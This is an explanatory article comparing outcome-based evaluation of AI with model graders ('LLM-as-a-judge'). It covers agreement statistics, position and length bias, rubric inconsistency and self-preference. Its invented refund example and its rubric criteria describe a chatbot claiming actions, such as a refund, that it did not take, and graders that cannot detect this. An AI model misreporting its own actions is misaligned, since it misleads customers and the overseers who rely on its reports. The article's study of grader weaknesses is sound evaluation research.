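# Judging AI by real-world outcomes or by other models' grades

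## Model graders, human raters and measured outcomes

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Developers evaluate one by giving it tasks and applying a rule that turns its answers into a measure of success, which is roughly the definition in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. People used to do most of the scoring that a simple program could not. Other language models now do much of it because they are fast and cheap, and their scores influence which systems companies release and what new models learn in training. How much to trust those scores depends on how well they track what happens when people use the answers.

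A program can score an answer to 17 times 23 by comparing it with 391, but a summary, a piece of advice or an apology to an angry customer has no single right version to compare with. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "We will refund you within five days," then "Expect your money back by Friday" scores low although it means much the same, while "We will not refund you within five days" scores high although it means the opposite. These measures correlate only weakly with human judgment on open-ended conversations, as Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues note in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), a paper from the digital bank Nubank.

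### How a model grader works

A model grader is a language model used to score or compare outputs. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", a phrase from the title of the 2023 study that introduced the MT-Bench test set.

Take an invented case. A customer tells an online shop that the $40 kettle she bought two weeks ago arrived cracked, and she wants her money back. The shop's chatbot apologizes, tells her that it has refunded $40 to her card and adds that the money should arrive within five working days. To grade this reply, a program joins some fixed instructions to the material of the case and sends the whole to the grader:

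> Below are a shop's refund policy, a customer's message and the support agent's reply. Rate from 1 (useless) to 5 (excellent) how well the reply deals with the customer's request. Give your reasons in one sentence, then the score.

The grader generates a verdict:

> The reply apologizes, applies the 30-day policy on damaged goods correctly and explains when the money will arrive. Score: 5.

The program extracts the grading model's score for each conversation, perhaps thousands of them, and averages these to get the chatbot's score. No step checks whether the shop sent any money. Unless the prompt includes a log of the chatbot's actions, the grading model cannot distinguish a false claim to have made a refund from a true one.

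The prompt above has the grader give a single score. In a pairwise comparison, the grader instead picks the better of two replies to the same customer, such as one from the current chatbot and one from a possible replacement. This avoids having to define the difference between a 4 and a 5, but the order of the replies can sway the choice. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) therefore presents every pair in both orders and measures the difference.

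A rubric splits the question into a written list of criteria. For the kettle, the criteria might be whether the chatbot checked the purchase date, whether it named the right amount and whether it claimed any action missing from the log. In the contact-center study, the grader judges whether the agent completed the task and whether it invented any actions, then gives five ratings from 1 to 5 on criteria such as following the workflow and using tools correctly. A fixed rule then determines whether the conversation passes. The agent must have completed the task, rightly transferred the customer or recognized the request as out of scope. It must also have a workflow rating of at least 4 and have invented no actions.

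Rubric grading leaves less room for taste because the grader assigns points against defined criteria and levels, a difference that *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) stresses. But a good overall impression can still affect the score on every criterion, which testing researchers call a halo effect. The grader's prompt in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) includes an explicit warning against this. A rubric can also omit what goes wrong. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a deployed food-ordering agent whose grader scored only intent, brand voice and personalization. In one batch of 100 rounds, the grader's alarm never went off, while people reading the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. Many of these involved the agent losing track of the order from one turn to the next, which the rubric did not cover.

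### Five checks on one refund

The shop could check the kettle reply in five ways. Here is how each might turn out.

| Check | What it goes by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model's grade | The text of the conversation and the policy | 5 out of 5 |
| Human rater's grade | The same text | 4 out of 5, "a little stiff" |
| Automatic test | The shop's payment records | Pass: a $40 refund to the customer's card is on file |
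| Acceptance by the person responsible | The conversation, the records and her own experience | The support manager closes the case |
| Outcome | What happened to the customer | The card had expired, the bank returned the money, and nine days later she writes again |

Human raters belong in the same category as model graders. Both read a transcript and give an opinion of it without finding out what happened to the customer afterwards. Human opinions of text are also less reliable than their standing suggests. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of twenty years of human evaluation in the field, which found that researchers rarely shared definitions of their criteria and often gave raters vague instructions. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language education, practitioners gave the same yes-or-no verdict 89.8% of the time, but much of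 that agreement would be expected by chance because one verdict was far more common than the other. On a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.36.

Studies of graders have to treat some verdict as correct, and this verdict is usually called the gold label. It may come from a rater, a test or an outcome, and a grader that matches it will repeat any errors it contains.

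The automatic test has one advantage over either reader, which is that it checks the payment records instead of the chatbot's account of them. Anthropic's guide makes this distinction with a travel agent that writes "Your flight has been booked". The guide defines the "outcome" as the final state of the environment, which in this case is whether the database holds a reservation. During development, though, the environment is simulated and there is no traveler. In the stricter sense, an outcome is a recorded event or state in the world that results from using an output and does not depend on a grader's opinion of that output. In the kettle example, the outcome is that the customer has her $40.

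The support manager's acceptance is also a judgment, made before the result is known. It is better informed, because she is responsible for the shop's refunds and may remember that refunds to old cards tend to fail.

### Reliability, validity, surrogates and closed loops

Reliability is how consistent a measurement's results are when someone repeats it. If the grader reads the kettle conversation ten times and gives it a 5 every time, it is reliable. Validity is how well a measurement captures what its users want to measure. If the shop wants to know whether customers get their money, that 5 is invalid.

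Averaging repeated runs reduces a grader's random error but not its bias. Suppose each score is *q* + *b* + *e*, where *q* is the true quality of the reply, *b* is a constant bias in the grader and *e* is a random error that changes from run to run. Averaging *k* independent runs divides the variance of the random error by *k* but leaves *b* unchanged, so the average converges on *q* + *b* rather than *q*.

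Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 2,377 student essays, most of them three times, and found that repeating a model's grade made it stable but not accurate. On the Brazilian essays, which were scored from 0 to 1000, the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average, although all twelve correlated about equally well with the human scores. Correlation measures whether two graders rank essays alike, so a constant gap between their scores doesn't affect it. But if a company releases any chatbot with an average grade above 4, such a gap could determine whether a chatbot is released.

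The distinction between two kinds of validity is central to the dispute over model graders. Chehbouni and colleagues separate convergent validity, where a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing, from predictive validity, where it predicts something relevant and observable. They write that early studies justified model graders mainly by convergent validity, using correlation with human ratings. *L2-Bench* cites the psychologist Samuel Messick for the view that validity depends less on agreement among raters than on how far scores correspond to real-world phenomena.

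A surrogate is a measure that stands in for the outcome because it is available sooner or costs less. The model's 5 and the refund on file are both surrogates, and figures from live customers can be too. Nubank surveys customers' satisfaction right after a support conversation and tracks the share of problems that customers resolve without a human agent. Our kettle buyer would have filled in the survey a week before her refund bounced. Gupta and colleagues note that a company can raise the satisfaction figure by passing hard cases to human agents, but this lowers the self-service figure.

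Now suppose the shop lets one model write the replies, a second grade them and a third rewrite the chatbot's instructions whenever the grades drop. Models then produce the outputs, the grades and the corrections in a closed loop, without using any measured outcome. The returned payment could recur every week without changing the grades. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) call the underlying problem circularity in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* and illustrate it with a search engine. If an evaluator counts a ranking formula's top ten documents as the correct ones, that formula automatically gets a perfect score.

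Their own data, from a 2024 search competition, show a milder version. They used a model grader to reorder the results of the competing systems, and human assessors judged the reordered results better than the originals. But when the same grader evaluated the reordered results, it scored twelve systems above 0.95 out of 1, while the human assessors' labels gave them scores between 0.68 and 0.72. The labels are also judgments, so the comparison shows that the grader overrated results it had reordered itself, but not how well the systems served people who were searching for something.

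### The case for outcomes

The argument for judging AI by outcomes rests on three premises:

1. A grade matters only as a prediction of consequences. The shop has no use for a 5 as such; it wants customers who get their refunds and stay.
2. Someone has to check that prediction against the consequences, as with any other forecast.
3. Another model's agreement does not check it. A second grader reading the same transcript knows no more about the expired card than the first.

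Grades may matter for more than predicting outcomes. A shop may want its chatbot to be truthful even when nobody would discover a lie, and a grade for truthfulness is then valuable in itself. A second grader adds information if the two graders make mistakes on different items, but models learn from overlapping text and may share mistakes, and some favor their own writing. How much a second grade adds therefore has to be tested.

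*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the position. Mondal and Bhardwaj want evaluators to measure utility, which they define as the change in what a person can do. They write this as *U* = *C*(after) − *C*(before), where *C* is a list of indicators of someone's ability to reach a goal in a given setting. The "before" can be the person's ability prior to using the system, or the same person's unaided ability at the same moment. The choice of baseline matters because a programmer may work faster with an assistant than without it today and still, after a year of relying on it, write worse code alone than at the start. They keep *U* as a separate list for each group of users, because an average can hide a loss for beginners when experts gain.

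Mondal and Bhardwaj support this with 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law. In one, a widely used hospital alarm for sepsis missed 67% of sepsis cases despite strong results in internal validation. The collection shows that good scores and poor results can coexist in many fields, but not how often they do, because it consists of failures and several involve ordinary predictive software that no language model had graded. Mondal and Bhardwaj answer the objection that measuring utility costs too much by arguing that its cost should be compared with the cost of the harm it prevents. They also propose cheap stand-in measures for everyday development, provided these are first calibrated on data from real use.

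Two other works are often cited in favor of judging AI by outcomes, and each supports part of that position. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap": results on tests before release do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the world. It cites a study in which models tuned to sound warm made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often than their counterparts, despite similar benchmark scores. This is a reason to check the predictions of any kind of test, and is not specific to model graders. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is subtitled "Don't Let AI be its Own Judge", but it proposes a better exam, with secret questions, sealed and supervised runs, and a community of reviewers independent of the developers. A chatbot could pass such an exam honestly and still make mistakes in use,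 such as sending refunds to expired cards.

### The case for model graders

Model graders are cheaper and faster than human raters. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a model grader's and human annotators' judgments of summaries of 522 support cases with an expert auditor's gold labels. The model worked about 15 times faster and came closer to the auditor on almost every measure. A company that can pay people to read only 200 conversations a month can have a model read every conversation, and can rerun the whole set after each change to the chatbot.

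Waiting for outcomes also has drawbacks. According to Anthropic's guide, monitoring a live system is reactive, since problems reach users before the developers hear of them, and a live trial takes days or weeks and tests only the changes a company has released. A grader can catch a rude or false reply before a customer receives it. Outcomes can also mislead about causes. The kettle refund failed because of an expired card, but a shop that looked only at the result might rewrite a good reply. Some outcomes are never recorded, so a customer who gives up and buys her next kettle elsewhere can look the same in the records as one who got her money.

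Nubank uses an automated grader and also checks its predictions against results with customers. The bank requires human raters to agree sufficiently with one another before it trusts the grader on the same criteria. Versions of its support agent that score well with the grader go on to an A/B test, in which some customers get the new version and others the old. For questions about card deliveries, the new agent raised the satisfaction measure by 37 percentage points and self-service by 29. Gupta and colleagues report a strong correlation between the scores before release and the results with customers, which is the best reason the bank has to rely on its grader between trials. But that correlation applies only to the grader as it was at the time. In Sunkavalli's essays, moving to another version of a model shifted scores by up to 133 points in 1000, so the bank would have to compare grades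 and results again after an upgrade.

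## How well model graders agree with people

Much of the early confidence in model graders came from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which compared the judgments of OpenAI's GPT-4 with the votes of people who had read the same answers. In that study, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. That comparison still holds, but the percentages behind it make the agreement look higher than it is.

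### The MT-Bench study

MT-Bench consists of 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and coding, and each question has a follow-up. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six chatbots, ranging from the weak LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answered all the questions. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes for either answer or a tie. GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

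When GPT-4 and a person both picked a winner, they agreed 85% of the time, while two people agreed 81% of the time. By the same measure, GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time on a sample of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put their own questions to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. These averages include many easy pairs. Agreement was about 70% for evenly matched chatbots and rose to nearly 100% when one was far better than the other. A developer choosing between two similar versions of a chatbot can expect agreement closer to 70%.

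Zheng and colleagues also reported several faults in their graders. To test the effect of order, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed each grader the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. An early Claude model did so in only 24%, because it usually picked whichever answer came first. To test the effect of length, they padded 23 answers with reworded copies of the answers' own list items. GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

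GPT-4 also accepted wrong arithmetic when grading. In one case, it compared two answers that gave the total price of some books as $115 and $295. It endorsed $295 and wrote out a sum to match, although it reached the correct total of $280 when it solved the problem separately. Across ten math questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. The number fell to 3 of 20 when GPT-4 first solved the problem separately and the grading prompt included its solution.

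### Correcting agreement for chance

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments on paired answers from MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, in areas such as math and coding. *JudgeBench* (2024) reported that a grader built on GPT-4o scored 57%, little better than guessing. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer, and developers use it to test the models that score answers during training.

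Norman and colleagues object to the usual way of reporting agreement, which is the percentage of items on which grader and person give the same label. They call this exact match. Two raters who labeled items at random would still agree on some of them, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here *p* is the share of items on which the two raters agree. The chance level *c* is the share on which they would agree if each assigned its labels at random but used each label as often as it actually did. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

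Suppose a person and a grader compare 200 pairs of answers. Each prefers the left answer in 100 pairs and the right answer in the other 100, and they agree on 170 pairs, so *p* is 0.85. By chance, both would pick left on a quarter of the pairs and right on another quarter, so *c* is 0.50. Kappa is then 0.35 / 0.50, or 0.70.

The same 85% agreement can mean much less when one label is far more common. Suppose the online shop has a person and a grader pass or fail 200 refund replies. Each passes 180, and they again agree on 170. Now *c* is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is only 0.03 / 0.18, or 0.17. The grader failed only 5 of the 20 replies that the person failed. Google warns companies in its guidance that when most items in a test set are fine, a lenient grader can look accurate while missing the errors, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026).

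### How ties turn 85% into 0.48

On MT-Bench, the 21 graders had exact-match scores of 79% to 85% but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues write that 85% agreement on this benchmark corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement among three equally common labels (left, right and tie). But with three such labels, *c* would be one third and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. With two, it would give 0.70, as in the example above.

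Most of what is missing comes from ties. Norman and colleagues calculate exact match without the comparisons that people called ties, but they include those comparisons in kappa, so the two figures describe different sets of cases.

In the 2023 data, agreement depends heavily on whether ties are counted. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdict with a person's in 1,343 cases. Both picked a winner in 859 of these, and they agreed on 85% of them. In the other 484, at least one of the two had declared a tie, or GPT-4 had changed its verdict with the order of the answers, which counted as a tie. They agreed on only about a third of these. Overall agreement was 66%. With chance agreement at one third, this gives a kappa of 0.49, almost the same as in the newer study.

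Including ties accounts for 19 of the 36 points between 0.85 and 0.49, and correcting for chance accounts for the other 17. If the correction comes first, ties account for 21 points and the correction for 15. Either way, slightly more than half of the gap arises because exact match leaves out ties.

The labels in JudgeBench and RewardBench include no ties, so they offer a check. With two equally common labels, the gap between exact match and kappa should equal the share of items on which grader and label disagree. This is nearly true of both benchmarks and far from true of MT-Bench:

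| Benchmark | Average exact match, 21 graders | Gap expected from chance alone | Average gap reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83% | 17 points | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 79% | 21 points | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 91% | 9 points | 10 points |

GPT-4 matched people about as well as they matched each other. When ties counted, two people agreed on 63% of the MT-Bench votes, which is a kappa of about 0.45, compared with about 0.48 for the graders by the same calculation. The "over 80% agreement" in the 2023 abstract covers only cases where both judges had a clear preference.

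### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers measure it by showing the grader every pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased grader picks the first answer half the time. Norman and colleagues report how far each grader's rate is from one half. On MT-Bench this distance ranged from 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small Alibaba model that chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time. Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash had a distance of 0.125.

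This measure of position bias can be zero even when swapping the answers changes some verdicts, because shifts toward the first position can cancel out shifts toward the second. Norman and colleagues therefore also count flips, which are pairs whose verdict changes when the order changes. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020 but flipped on 18% of the MT-Bench pairs.

Graders flip more often on hard items. The median grader flipped on 9% of pairs on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where GPT-4o-mini reached 38%. Two of the strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, flipped on only about 2% of the JudgeBench pairs. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 150,000 evaluations by 15 graders and found that position bias depends strongly on the quality gap between the two answers. This helps explain why the 2023 test, which used nearly equivalent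 answers, produced so many reversals.

To reduce the effect of answer order, Zheng and colleagues proposed running each comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of grading runs. It also produces a tie whenever the verdict changes with the order, so a grader whose verdicts often change will settle few close comparisons.

### Length bias

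Length bias is a preference for longer answers even when they are no better. Norman and colleagues measure it as the correlation between a grader's verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 graders, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They conclude that length bias is much less of a problem than it was in 2023, but caution that they tested only one set of grading instructions.

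Longer answers usually differ in content too, so a correlation across ordinary answers does not isolate the effect of length. A more direct test is to edit an answer and see whether the verdict changes. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, built such tests for 12 biases. To test for length bias, they had a model lengthen one answer without adding information. To test for deference to authority, they had it add an invented book citation. A grader without the bias gives the same verdict before and after the edit.

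*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports a padding test on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs of answers. Measured length bias was 0.547 for a very small Qwen model and about 0.13 for MiniMax's models, including M2.7. In Norman and colleagues' study, M2.7 had a length correlation of 0.0004, the lowest of all 21 graders. The two scales are not comparable, but a grader can have almost no correlation with length and still respond to padding. Length bias has become smaller since 2023, but the padding test suggests it has not disappeared.

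### How a grader can repeat itself and still be wrong

A grader's test-retest reliability is its consistency over repeated runs. A grader that always picks the first answer will give the same verdicts every time it is run. On 100 pairs in which the better answer comes first half the time, it will be right on only 50, which is what guessing would achieve, and its kappa will be 0.

Qwen 3 8B grades consistently, but it repeats the same preference for one answer position in every run. Its test-retest reliability on MT-Bench was 0.992 out of 1. Both that score and its position bias were the highest among the graders Norman and colleagues tested for repeatability. On JudgeBench, its repeatability was 0.979, but swapping the two answers changed 37% of its verdicts, and its kappa with the correct labels was only 0.29.

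Norman and colleagues also ran the graders at temperature 0, which makes verdicts more repeatable by removing most of the randomness from a model's output. They cite earlier work in which graders repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at this setting but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

A model grader may also repeat a verdict but give different reasons for it. In *The Stability Trap* (2026), graders checked whether AI systems for human resources had followed their instructions, and repeated verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. When the instructions involved counting, however, the stated reasoning was as little as 19% stable, because the graders invented different numbers. A company that keeps the explanations as an audit record could find a different justification for the same verdict each time.

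### Why rankings change between benchmarks

A company that chooses a grader for its agreement with people on MT-Bench may get one that does poorly on JudgeBench. In Norman and colleagues' tables, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranks 5th on MT-Bench but 20th of 21 on JudgeBench, where its kappa is 0.28. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranks 15th on MT-Bench and 7th on JudgeBench, with a kappa of 0.65 on the latter.

One reason is that the graders' kappas on MT-Bench are very close together. All 21 lie within 14 points, and neighbors in the ranking differ by less than one point on average, so small differences can move a grader several places. On JudgeBench the range is 60 points. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, three generations of OpenAI models, have nearly identical kappas on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457) but very different ones on JudgeBench (0.309, 0.487 and 0.606).

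The benchmarks also test different abilities. JudgeBench requires a grader to find the correct answer, whereas a grader can match a person's preference between two blog posts without being able to notice a faulty proof. Newer models are much better at finding the correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each picked it on 96% of the JudgeBench pairs, even though Norman and colleagues had switched off or restricted step-by-step reasoning in most models that offer it. These two were the only graders to rank in the top three on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench. Yang and colleagues also found no overall winner when they tested other graders on four datasets.

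The way a benchmark stores its data can also distort scores. RewardBench's usual software always puts the chosen answer first, so the correct label is "first" for every pair. A grader's chance agreement then equals its actual agreement, and kappa is 0 however good the grader is. After Norman and colleagues randomized the order, the kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

### Verdicts that do not follow from the rubric

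Rubrics should let readers see which criteria produced a grade, but this works only if the overall verdict depends on the scores for the separate criteria. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. Four graders compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict.

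Feuer and colleagues fitted equations that predict the overall verdict from the five scores, then measured how much of the variation in the verdicts the best equation left unexplained. If a grader always combined its scores the same way, almost none of the variation would be unexplained. The unexplained share was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 and 90% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with reasoning turned off. With reasoning on, DeepSeek's figure fell to 71%.

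Some of this variation may be legitimate. Graders had instructions to consider how much each criterion mattered for the question, and a single equation cannot capture weights that change between questions. But all four graders had the same instructions, and changing weights alone are unlikely to explain a range from 26% to 90%. Scores on the five criteria were also very similar, with a rank correlation above 0.93 for most pairs, so a separate score for style added little to the score for correctness.

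### Rules in a longer list

Graders can also apply the same rule differently depending on whether they check it alone or alongside other rules. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six graders 500 conversations and 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published specification for its models. Each grader checked every conversation against one rule at a time, and also against the whole list at once.

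In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot replies that it is generally considered safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, such as medical advice, but found none when it checked all 57 rules, including that one.

Depending on the grader, between 65% and 79% of the rules had significantly different violation rates in the two settings, and in almost all of these cases the grader was more lenient with the longer list. Liao and colleagues call a grader inconsistent on a conversation when its verdict on the whole list differs from the verdict that its separate checks imply. Graders were inconsistent on about 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57.

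Part of that rise may occur because checking more rules separately creates more chances for a false alarm, and one violation counts as breaking the whole list. If each check had a 2% chance of a false alarm, 57 independent checks would wrongly flag 68% of harmless conversations. But this cannot explain why a grader finds fewer violations of the same rule when the other rules are present.

The graders are inconsistent in how they apply each rule, not in how they combine the results. When Liao and colleagues made them write a verdict on each rule before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always followed from the individual ones. This prompt reduced inconsistency in three graders but increased it in two. Retraining a grader worked better, and so did rewriting the rules to make their relationships explicit.

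The experiment has no gold labels, so it does not show which of two conflicting verdicts is right. Some leniency could come from sensibly reading each rule in light of the whole list, as lawyers read a clause in light of the rest of a statute. In another of Liao and colleagues' examples, a chatbot tells a person who feels "a bit buzzed" to take the wheel from a drunker driver. A grader that checked only the rule on illegal behavior found a violation, but with all 57 rules it treated the reply as safety advice. The developer who writes the rules needs to decide which reading should prevail, because otherwise the verdict may depend on the length of the list.

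### What agreement with raters cannot show

High agreement does not show that a grader has judged the quality people care about. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, trained a simple program to predict the human votes in MT-Bench from surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. It matched 67% of the votes that picked a winner, where guessing would match 50%. On RewardBench, a rule that always chooses the shorter answer is right 60% of the time. People may have good reasons to prefer a well-formatted answer, but part of a grader's agreement with them can evidently come from surface features rather than from what the answers mean.

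Chen and colleagues then tested whether graders detect a change in meaning. They edited scientific claims, for example by turning "may improve" into "improves", and three people checked which edits made a claim go further than its evidence. Seven graders, mostly small or inexpensive models, kept the same verdict after 95% of the edits that didn't change the meaning. But they changed it after only 32% of the edits that made the claim too strong and 21% of those that removed a hedge. The best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56%. Chen and colleagues had set each grader's threshold so that harmless edits rarely changed its verdict, and a looser threshold would have caught more of the real changes but produced more false alarms.

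Agreement can also rise without the answers improving. When a person in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's reasoning. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have pointed out something they had missed or argued well for the wrong answer, and it is impossible to tell which from the votes alone. JudgeBench avoids this problem where an answer is either right or wrong, but many of the tasks people give to graders have no answer key.

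Zheng and colleagues wrote the MT-Bench questions as test questions, so nobody relied on the answers and there was no later result to compare with the votes. In the kettle case, a grader that matched the human raters perfectly would still have missed the returned payment.

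## Whether models favor their own answers

In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 graded answers from six chatbots, including its own. Self-preference is a grader's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from other sources. Early studies reported a lot of it, but later studies with better controls attributed much of that to other causes. Some self-preference remained, and the later studies also found graders that favor other models' answers.

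### The link with self-recognition

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether graders prefer their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. Each model then saw one of its own summaries beside one from another source and was asked, separately, which was better and which it had written. All three favored their own summaries disproportionately. GPT-4 also identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

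The researchers then used fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, to raise self-recognition above 90% in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition. In another test, the researchers labeled each summary with its source and sometimes swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring whichever summary carried their own name, but on the other set the labels made no clear difference.

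Panickssery and colleagues describe this as initial evidence that recognition causes preference. Models they had trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, showed the same linear relationship between the two. A causal link would produce this pattern, but so would a third factor that affects both, such as how confident a model becomes in any choice between two texts.

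They also had no independent labels of quality. Their best evidence that some of the preference was undeserved was that two models' rates of choosing their own summaries added up to more than 100%. Suppose GPT-4 chooses its own summary in 70 of 100 pairs with GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 chooses its own in 60 of the same 100. Then each model prefers its own summary in at least 30 pairs, and at most one of them can be right about each pair.

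### Deserved and undeserved preference

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. To separate this from bias, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used math problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, all of which have checkable answers. Eleven graders compared their own answers with those of seven other models. When exactly one of the two answers was right, the researchers could tell whether a grader that preferred its own answer was correct to do so.

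When Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a math problem, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. If its answer is the correct one in 96 of 100 pairs with one right and one wrong answer, a grader that always chose its own answer would be right 96% of the time and still miss all of its own errors. The 97% therefore reflects the model's ability in math more than its grading.

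Stronger models made fewer errors, but on math and multiple-choice questions they were more likely to favor their own answers when those answers were wrong. Chen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence and warn that strong graders could dismiss better answers from other models.

### Replacing the grader's wrong answer with another model's

There is another possible reason for a grader to choose its own wrong answer. If it could not solve the problem, it may be unable to tell any wrong answer from the right one, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a test for this:

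1. Take a question that the grader answered wrongly and a reference model answered correctly. Measure the probability that the grader votes for its own answer over the correct one.
2. Find another model that also got the question wrong. Put its answer in place of the grader's and measure the probability again.
3. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average the difference over many questions.

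For a question *x*, the difference is

Δ(*x*) = *s*(*x*, own wrong answer, right answer) − *s*(*x*, another model's wrong answer, right answer)

where *s* is the probability that the grader votes for the first answer listed. Suppose the question is 17 times 23. The reference answer is 391, the grader's own answer was 381 and another model's was 401. If the grader votes for 381 over 391 with a probability of 54%, and for 401 over 391 with a probability of 34%, then Δ is 20 percentage points. The older method would have counted all 54 points as undeserved self-preference.

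These are roughly the averages for Qwen2.5-72B on math problems, although they come from only 20 questions. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 33% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 38% of the time, so it showed no self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to four earlier experimental set-ups, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, grader uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Only 51% of the results remained statistically significant, and 44% showed no bias or a negative one. The news summaries from 2024 showed a negative bias, with GPT-4 voting for its own inferior summaries 47–49% of the time and for other models' inferior summaries 67–70% of the time. But GPT-5 labeled which summaries were inferior, so those labels are also a model's judgments.

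The 89.6% figure makes the remaining bias look more consistently small than it is. It averages the percentage reductions from separate experiments, and those where the measured bias turned negative count as reductions of more than 100%, which offsets cases where much of the bias remained. For example, 37% of the measured bias remained for Qwen2.5-72B on math problems, and 36% remained for Llama 3.3 70B on multiple-choice questions.

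The method also assumes that the two wrong answers are equally hard to reject, but another model's mistake might be more obvious. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacement answers that reached the same wrong result as the grader's own answer. The findings were similar but less precise.

Even a grader with no preference for its own text can rank itself too high. Suppose it accepts 10% of wrong answers to questions it can solve and 50% of wrong answers to questions it can't. All of its own mistakes are on questions it can't solve, so it accepts half of them. If half of a rival's mistakes are on questions the grader can solve, it accepts only 30% of the rival's mistakes. The replacement test would rightly find no self-preference, even though the grader gains an undeserved advantage.

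### Where the bias remains

Rubrics leave less room for taste, so they might also reduce self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models grade their own and one another's work against yes-or-no criteria. They measured how often each grader passed a criterion when the output had failed it. They divided this rate for the grader's own outputs by the rate for outputs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

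On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the criteria were tests that the code had to pass, and the gold labels came from running the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had a ratio of 20. Since no rate can exceed 100%, GPT-5 must have wrongly passed at most about 5% of the failed tests in unrelated models' code. This low error rate is part of the reason its ratio is so large.

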